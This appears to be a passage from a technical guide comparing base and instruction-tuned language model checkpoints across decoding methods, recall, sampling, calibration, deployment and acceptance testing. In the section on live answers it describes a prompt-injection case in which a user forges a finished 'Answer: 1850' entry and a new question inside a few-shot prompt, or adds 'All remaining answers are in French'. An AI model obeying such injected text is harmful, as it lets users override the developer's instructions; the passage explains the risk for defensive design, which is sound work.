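2. It takes the ten most probable first tokens, instead of only the top one.
3. From each of these tokens, the model continues with greedy decoding, which gives ten different outputs.
4. The software finds the final answer in each output and measures how confident the model was in it.
5. It returns the answer with the highest confidence.

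The confidence is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \Big( p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t}) \Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the most probable and second most probable tokens at position $t$. If their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, the gap is 0.96.

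Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, Google's PaLM 2 Large answered "odd" with greedy decoding, with a confidence of 0.117. The output that started with the eighth candidate token gave the year, 1964, and then the correct answer, "even", with a confidence of 0.978.

Ordinary sampling doesn't have the same effect as chain-of-thought decoding, because most samples begin with the same few tokens. On the school maths test GSM8K, voting over ten sampled outputs raised the base Mistral 7B's score only from 9.9% to 12.9%, while chain-of-thought decoding raised it to 25.1%. Sampling and voting with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 39.4%. A later method, *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), chooses from a wider range of first tokens, because the few most likely ones often lead to nearly identical wrong solutions.

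Wang and Zhou also applied the method to the tuned Mistral 7B.

| Test | Base, greedy | Base, chain-of-thought decoding | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Even or odd birth year | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

With the better decoding method, the base model scored higher on two of the three tests than the tuned model did with greedy decoding. When both models used the same method, the tuned model scored higher on all three. A researcher who changed the decoding for only the base model could have reported the opposite ranking on those two tests.

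### Twenty attempts at school maths

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compared eight pairs of base and tuned models on pass@20, the share of questions for which at least one of 20 outputs is correct. The table shows the GSM8K results for five of the pairs.

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
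| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

The base version of Llama 3 70B outscored the tuned version by almost 33 points without examples and by 4 points with eight examples. The researchers conclude that tuned models depend more on familiar prompt patterns than on reasoning, but the base and tuned models were tested under very different conditions.

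The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, so their 20 outputs each started with a different token. The tuned models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so at 0.05 the power is 20. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second token's chance drops to about 0.03%. The choice of token varies much only when the top probabilities are nearly equal, so many of a tuned model's 20 attempts were probably near-identical.

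Duplicate attempts can greatly lower a model's pass@20 score. If a model solves a question in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If all 20 attempts are the same, the chance stays at 10%.

The two groups' answers were also extracted differently. A second model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from each base model's output and ignored everything after it, including any questions the base model had invented. The tuned models had to format their own reasoning and answer as JSON. Their prompt also asked them to "generate the required score", which is an odd way to describe the answer to a school maths problem.

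Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84%, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 67.63%. The gap probably comes from a problem with the answer format or extraction, rather than the tiny model being better at school maths. Counting the unreadable outputs would be a simple check. Worked examples fixed most of the problem, which is consistent with their showing the larger models what format was required.

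*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) points out that scores can't show the effect of changing a prompt if the two prompts lead to different response formats and the scorer handles one format better. The same applies when comparing two checkpoints. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the base Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one scoring program and 0.8 points higher with another. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's lead fell from 12.4 points to zero. The results differed partly because the programs didn't recognize the same ways of writing a fraction.

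The study also reports large leads for base models on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, but some of those results look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models. Another row of base results appears twice, under Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt and under Qwen3-8B with a different one. The leads reported for small base models on this test are therefore not reliable evidence.

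The GSM8K results support the narrower claim that large base models can solve nearly every problem in the test within 20 varied attempts, even without examples. A user who gets only one answer would receive a correct one less often. The researchers left testing tuned models with the same sampling method to future work.

### Comparisons under more similar conditions

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), a study of how to estimate a model's uncertainty, gave worked examples to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on several tests. A separate model judged whether each answer agreed in meaning with the reference, so an answer wasn't marked wrong just for being longer. On the tests with supplied text, the tuned version scored higher, the reverse of what Cuconasu and colleagues found for most models.

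| Test | Supplied text | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 63% | 69% |
| WebQuestions | None | 47% | 40% |
| CoQA (conversation about a story) | Yes | 74% | 80% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | Yes | 53% | 72% |

The tuned model also led by 3 to 4 points on two multiple-choice tests. Each model received prompts suited to it, so the prompts differed: the tuned model's included instructions, such as to answer briefly. The base model led on WebQuestions, so the outcome still depends on the questions.

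In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned models without having them generate text. They asked about American survey statistics, such as how common diabetes is among people of a certain age and income, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the option letters with the survey data. Across 94 tasks, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version in all five families, although tuning lowered scores on some individual tasks for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. This is weak evidence about knowledge, because every model did badly. The best average was 17 on a scale where 0 is no better than a simple guess and 100 matches the survey.

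The order of the passages can also favour one checkpoint. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that base models such as Llama 3 8B lost more accuracy than tuned ones when the right document was in the middle of the list. Cuconasu and colleagues put the best-matching passages directly next to the question, a sensible practice that may have spared the base models some of those losses.

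Tuning may make a model worse at reading supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few requests in the instruction datasets it examined depend on a supplied passage. When the researchers marked those requests with a special token during training and again in testing, the models did better on reading tests such as SQuAD.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested three model families on supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Tuned models were more likely than base models to reject a brief false statement and answer from memory. When the false claim came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence, both versions followed it in 88% to 100% of cases. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most base models followed contradictory statements at least as often as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B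 was an exception, with the tuned version agreeing 18.1% more often.

Whether following the text is a strength depends on the documents. The system should use the retrieved page if a museum changed its opening hours after the model's training ended, but it helps if the model doesn't always follow the text when the passage is, for example, a forum post with a wrong date. Neither study measured whether the outputs would be usable in a question-answering system.

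### When a base model does recall more

The best recent evidence for base models comes from Khalil and Mourad's *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026). They entered a competition in which models with up to 32 billion parameters had to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where a person died. About one item in five had no valid answer, and for those the system had to return nothing.

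The base model finished sentences instead of answering questions. For areas, the prompt listed completed sentences about other places and ended with "The total area of Vygozero is", so the obvious continuation was a number. The base Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1. The tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface, even though its system also had worked examples and a step that checked each candidate answer.

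Those two systems differed in more than their weights, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system with the base and tuned checkpoints of four models. The table gives the score lost by switching to the tuned weights. The other columns give the percentage of areas, in a smaller test of 100, for which at least one sampled answer was within 5% of the true value.

| Model | Score lost with tuned weights | Base: correct at least once | Tuned: correct at least once |
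|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

For Gemma 3 27B, the weights alone account for about three quarters of the original gap of 0.116. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts, but a limited number of samples can't establish that, because a fact missing from them may still come up with another prompt. However, the tuned model's most frequent answer was also right less often, in 58% of cases compared with 88% for the base model given the same kind of prompt. Something in Gemma 3's tuning evidently made these facts harder to recall. Gemma 2 27B lost nothing in the full test, so instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect.

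Which model scores higher also depends on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that base Qwen3 models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", a task close to ordinary text. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic. The base models could work out the number but often chose the wrong verb before it.

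Gemma's answers were usable in large part because of the software that processed them. It collected 64 to 256 samples per item, cut each one at the first line break and kept only answers that recurred often enough. For the city where someone died, an answer had to appear in at least 40% of 128 samples. If no answer met the threshold, the system returned an empty result. A separate prompt first checked whether the person was still alive, because the model sometimes named a city consistently for someone who hadn't died.

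A base model can therefore be used in a system that abstains, even if it does not follow an instruction to write "NO-RES". The approach suits answers that are numbers or short lists, because software can tell whether two samples agree. It also needs questions with known answers to set the thresholds, which Khalil and Mourad had to refit whenever they changed the number of samples or the number of examples in the prompt.

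## Choosing a checkpoint for an application

The tuned checkpoint is the right default for most question-answering systems. A base checkpoint is worth testing for jobs where nobody reads the raw output, such as scoring options or collecting hundreds of samples, and for projects where the developer will do the tuning.

### What developers recommend and still release

Alibaba's Qwen team writes on the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base that the weights are intended for fine-tuning, experiments with examples in the prompt and other development work, "not direct interaction". The team uses the same words for the 2-billion-parameter version.

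*Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card, is less explicit about which checkpoint to use. It covers both the base and tuned versions and lists chatbots among the intended uses, but its benchmark table contains results only for tuned models, and its sample code loads a tuned checkpoint. A developer who downloads the base weights because of the 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, is relying on the tuned model's score.

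Several leading open model families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, still include base weights. DeepSeek also offers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base alongside the tuned model. According to DeepSeek's model card, the base model has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks the availability of base and tuned weights separately, listed base checkpoints for Olmo 3, Apertus and SmolLM3 in August 2026.

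*What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026) reports that Meta, whose Llama models feature in many of the older comparisons, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without weights. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in June. A developer who insists on a base checkpoint therefore gives up the strongest models, which companies offer only in tuned form.

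### Live answers to users

A system that answers the public should run on a tuned model. Worked examples in the prompt can supply much of the answer format that a base model lacks, but the model still has no trained refusals and no firm separation between the developer's text and the user's.

A base model may refuse a request or comply with it, because people do both in its training text. A refusal among the worked examples in the prompt, like the one in URIAL, helps with similar requests but covers very little of what users ask.

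Filtering the pretraining data doesn't replace training a model to decline requests. Google DeepMind removed child abuse material and some personal information from Gemma 4's pretraining data, which limits what the model can reproduce. The company reports very few policy violations in its safety tests but doesn't give a separate figure for the base model.

The second gap is that nothing in the prompt's text distinguishes the developer's lines from the user's. Suppose the travel site inserts each user's question into the few-shot bridge prompt. A user types a question, adds a line with "Answer: 1850", and then writes a new passage and question. The prompt now contains a finished fourth entry and an open fifth one, so the base model continues by answering the fifth.

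Software can prevent this forgery by stripping line breaks and labels from user input, but stripping them doesn't help against an ordinary sentence such as "All remaining answers are in French."

With a tuned model, the software can prevent user text from being converted into the chat template's special tokens, so a user can't forge them. Many tuned models have also learned to give priority to a system message, the part of the template reserved for the developer's instructions. Gemma 4, for example, supports system messages natively. The template makes a tuned model less likely to obey instructions hidden in a user's message or a retrieved page, but the model sometimes still does.

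A product that has to answer questions and also continue text, for instance to autocomplete a sentence, may not need a second checkpoint. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that tuned Qwen3 models gave reasonable output on both unfinished text and formatted requests.

### Questions about documents

A tuned model is also the better first choice for answering from a company's documents, because the system has to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. The base models' lead in the 2024 retrieval study came partly from answers that the prompt's instructions prohibited.

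Which tuned model to choose depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missed one. For example, Adlakha and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B abstained 57.8% of the time when given the right passage and 97.8% when given an irrelevant one, while Alpaca's abstention rate was zero in both cases. Both models are obsolete, but the trade-off between wrong and missed answers still applies.

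Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80 questions out of 100. Llama 2 then declines about 46 questions that it should have answered, and answers fewer than one of the other 20. Alpaca answers all 20 without any support. If a missed answer costs 1 and an unsupported answer costs $c$, the two models cost the same when

$$46.2 + 0.44\,c = 20\,c, \qquad c \approx 2.4$$

This calculation ignores wrong answers that a model gives when it has the right passage. If an unsupported answer does more than about 2.4 times the harm of a missed one, Llama 2, which declines too often, is the better choice. That would be likely for questions about medication and less likely for questions about opening hours. A developer can do the same calculation for any two checkpoints after measuring how often each declines with and without the right passage.

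A base model is an option for short answers if the system can generate many samples per question and abstain when they differ, as in Khalil and Mourad's competition entry.

### Extraction and option scoring

For extraction into a schema, the tuned checkpoint should again come first. Constrained decoding can make either model's output valid, but it doesn't make the values correct. If every document has the same layout, a base model with a few worked examples is a sensible second candidate. For a large and stable job, a small model trained on the exact schema may beat both, since this training improved the values as well as the structure in *STAGE*.

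Either checkpoint may do better at option scoring. The model writes nothing, so most of the base model's weaknesses don't apply, but base models still had no overall advantage in the studies of false beliefs and American survey statistics. A base model suits prompts that read as unfinished sentences, while a tuned model suits questions in its chat template. Testing both on a few hundred questions with known answers takes little time.

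### Sampling from a population

Base models have a clearer advantage when an application needs varied answers in the right proportions. Survey researchers, for example, sometimes use a model in place of human respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question and treat the response as one sample from the answers such people would give. This works only if repeated responses vary as people's answers do.

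Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested a simpler version in which the prompt states the proportions. It might ask for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one answer per call. They made 200 calls for each target and measured the total variation distance between the stated and actual proportions:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

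Here $p_i$ is the stated share of option $i$ and $q_i$ is its share of the model's answers. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers A scores 0.30 on the 70/30 target. Chance raises the score slightly, so a perfect sampler drawing 200 times from five equally likely options would average about 0.06. The table gives the mean over five targets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
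|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tuned | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen2.5's distances on the five targets were 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50. A program that always returned the same option, chosen from the most likely ones, would get exactly these scores. But tuning brought Llama closer to the 70/30 target, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for the base version.

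Two further experiments link the loss to instruction tuning and later training stages. In the OLMo-2 family, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model, so additional training doesn't in itself cause the problem.

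Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the tuning's weight changes they added to the base version of Qwen2.5, keeping the prompt the same. The distance was 0.20 with none of the changes, 0.46 with all of them and 0.52 with 125%.

Raising the temperature hardly helps when the model is this certain. On some targets, the log-probability of GPT-4o's first choice was more than 14 above that of its second. Dividing by the temperature shrinks this gap, but a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would have to be about 17, and the API allows at most 2.

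The three base models were still poor samplers, and all missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. They had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

If an application only needs the overall proportions of answers, asking a tuned model to describe them works better than sampling from either checkpoint. GPT-4o missed the stated targets by 0.52 on average when it gave one answer per call, but by only 0.03 when it wrote out the proportions as JSON. Software can then draw answers in those proportions with an ordinary random number generator.

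Asking the model once for the proportion of people choosing each answer also worked better on 100 real questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys. This missed the true proportions by 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers from 100 simulated people per question. For simulations that need a separate answer from each person, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

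The comparison of base and tuned models used only stated proportions. Without data on how people answer, it doesn't show that a base model would imitate real respondents better.

### Probabilities that can be trusted

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. A system that abstains below a confidence threshold needs a calibrated model, or at least one that gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

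The sampling results suggest that tuning may harm calibration, but the evidence is indirect because Jang and colleagues excluded factual recall from their study. They found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and survey question. If a tuned model repeats its factual answers as rigidly, agreement between samples no longer indicates whether an answer is likely to be correct. A base model would then be the better choice for a system that abstains when samples disagree.

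Developers can use their own questions to check whether a checkpoint's probabilities match its accuracy. They record the probability of each answer, sort the answers into bands such as 60% to 80%, and compare each band's average probability with its share of correct answers. If accuracy rises steadily from band to band but the probabilities are too high, developers can fit a correction on those questions. If accuracy is about the same in every band, the probabilities are useless for deciding when to abstain.

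### Base or tuned weights as a starting point

A developer with a few hundred examples of a company's questions should usually start from the instruction-tuned weights. The model already answers questions, stops when the answer is complete, and refuses some requests, so the examples only have to teach the task. The main risk is that training removes some of that behaviour. Mixing the original model's answers to general requests into the training data can largely prevent this.

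The base weights make more sense for a developer who plans full tuning with a new chat format, or who first wants to continue pretraining on a large collection of raw documents. They also suit products that depend on varied output, since a tuned checkpoint may have lost that variety.

Qwen trained the chat template's special tokens while pretraining its base checkpoint, so that developers can fine-tune it with LoRA without also training the embeddings. The embeddings are the table that turns each token into numbers. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, this table has 248,320 rows of 4,096 numbers, about a billion in all, so not training it saves a lot of memory.

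The same preparation raises doubts about whether the checkpoint is untuned enough for research into what tuning does. Qwen describes it as "pre-trained only" but also lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", where post-training covers instruction tuning and everything after it. The second label may be left over from the tuned model's card, since Qwen lists only "Pretraining" for the older Qwen3-8B-Base. A user who wanted to build a complete tuning process asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received any instruction, preference or tool-use training. Anyone who needs a firm answer is better off with a family such as OLMo, whose developers publish the whole training process.

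Reinforcement learning can start from either a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained search agents from both versions of Qwen2.5. A search agent alternates between reasoning and searching until it has enough information to answer. Their method, MultiSearch, makes the model send three queries at a time and then write down the useful parts of the results.

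The main reward measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. If the answer earns some of that reward, the model also gets small bonuses for sending several queries and for notes that contain the right answer. The tuned model led early in training, but the base model gradually caught up and ended at a similar or higher level.

The tuned model's early lead is to be expected, because it can already follow the prompt's instruction to put searches, notes and answers inside particular tags. A base model learns to do this mainly from the rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits from instruction tuning later hold the tuned model back. The table compares the final results of several training methods on the 7-billion-parameter models, measured as the average percentage of exact matches across seven question-answering benchmarks.

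| Training method | From base weights | From tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSearch | 44.5 | 42.2 |
| MultiSearch with a simpler way of combining rewards | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| AutoRefine | 43.4 | 39.7 |
| ZeroSearch | 34.5 | 31.7 |
| Search-R1 | 35.0 | 39.6 |

The base weights score higher in four rows, but Search-R1 does almost five points better from tuned weights. With the 3-billion-parameter models, MultiSearch's lead from base weights shrinks to 0.6 points, and Search-R1 again does better from tuned weights. Most of the scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the rows are less comparable than the columns. Neither set of weights is better in every case, so a developer with enough computing time should try both. For a short training run, the tuned weights are the safer choice.

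Qwen2.5 may also be an unusually easy base model to train, because it already tends to answer bare questions. A base model that usually continues the text of a question instead of answering it could take much longer to catch up, or fail to earn enough rewards to learn from. MultiSearch's rewards cover only searching and answering, so an agent trained this way from base weights has not been trained to refuse requests. The developer would have to add this training before letting the public use the agent.

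### How a base checkpoint gets deployed by mistake

The names of checkpoints make mistakes easy, because developers follow opposite conventions.

| Family | Base checkpoint | Tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | gemma-4-31B | gemma-4-31B-it |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Qwen3.5-9B |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

A team that has been using Qwen3.5-9B and switches to Gemma by choosing the plain name again ends up with a base model.

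Hosting companies also use "base model" in another sense. Fireworks AI's *Qwen3.5 9B* (2026) lists the model's kind as "Base model", although Qwen describes these weights as post-trained. Fireworks AI lets customers fine-tune the model, so "base" most likely means the version without a customer's changes.

The serving software may not reveal the mistake. A server usually has two endpoints, one that continues plain text and one that applies a chat template to a list of messages. The template normally comes with the model's tokenizer files. If the template is missing, some servers reject the chat request, which exposes the problem immediately. Others fall back on a default template, which adds markers that may never have appeared in the base model's training data.

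A base checkpoint whose files include a chat template can be used for chat without triggering a warning. Hugging Face tags Qwen's Qwen3-8B-Base as "conversational", and the commands suggested on the model's page for the serving programs vLLM and SGLang send "What is the capital of France?" to the chat endpoint. The equivalent commands on the page for the base Gemma 4 31B send "Once upon a time," to the text-completion endpoint. Hugging Face probably generates these commands based on whether a model's files contain a template.

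The question about France is also a poor check, because "Paris" is a likely continuation for nearly any base model. A better check is to supply a passage that doesn't contain the answer, require "unknown" in a specific JSON field, and look at what ended the output. It also helps to record the checkpoint's full name and version in the configuration, and to have the server log the exact text the model receives after templating.

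### An acceptance test

Before release, a developer should test the finished system on the production server, with the template, decoding rule, stop strings and parser it will use after release. A few hundred questions are enough to find common failures. The questions should come from real users if possible, and should include some with typos and some that the documents can't answer. Three hundred rewordings of 30 questions are a much weaker test than 300 different questions, because failures on related questions tend to occur together.

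The test should give a separate result for each of the four requirements of a usable answer. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma et al., 2026) did this for format in a test of 172 open models on medical exams. Besides accuracy, it reported how often a model returned only an option letter, as the prompt required. This rate ranged from 87.3% for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 99.2% for the DeepSeek-R1 family.

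When an output contained more than a letter, Bi and colleagues' software looked for a phrase such as "the answer is B" and otherwise took the first option letter it found. It applied the same rules to every model, which is fair for a ranking, but in an acceptance test these extra rules would hide failures unless the production parser has them too. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record how many of each model's outputs were cut off at the length cap. A developer needs that number because a longer cap may fix those failures.

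The next table shows an example of a complete result, with invented failure counts for 300 questions. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with each count at 95% confidence.

| Requirement | How to measure it | Failures | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | A person, or a second model that people have spot-checked, labels each output | 0 | 1.0% |
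| Ends | The server log shows the length cap, or a stop string cut into the answer | 1 | 1.6% |
| Readable | The production parser rejects the output | 3 | 2.6% |
| Obeys the conditions | Code checks word limits and language; labelled questions check abstention | 10 | 5.6% |

Accuracy is a fifth measurement, which the developer makes on the usable answers only.

The first row may look surprising, because zero failures sounds like a perfect result. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

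$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A system that fails on nearly 1% of questions can still pass 300 in a row. At 10,000 questions a day, it would fail about 100 times. After $n$ questions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, so a developer needs about 3,000 questions without a failure to show a rate below 0.1%.

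The limit is looser for any requirement that applies to only some of the questions. If 60 of the 300 have no answer in the documents and the system correctly abstains on all 60, it could still fail to abstain on up to 4.9% of such questions. If wrong answers would be a serious problem, these questions deserve a larger share of the test. The developer should repeat the whole test after any change to the checkpoint, the template or the serving software, because each can break a system that passed before.
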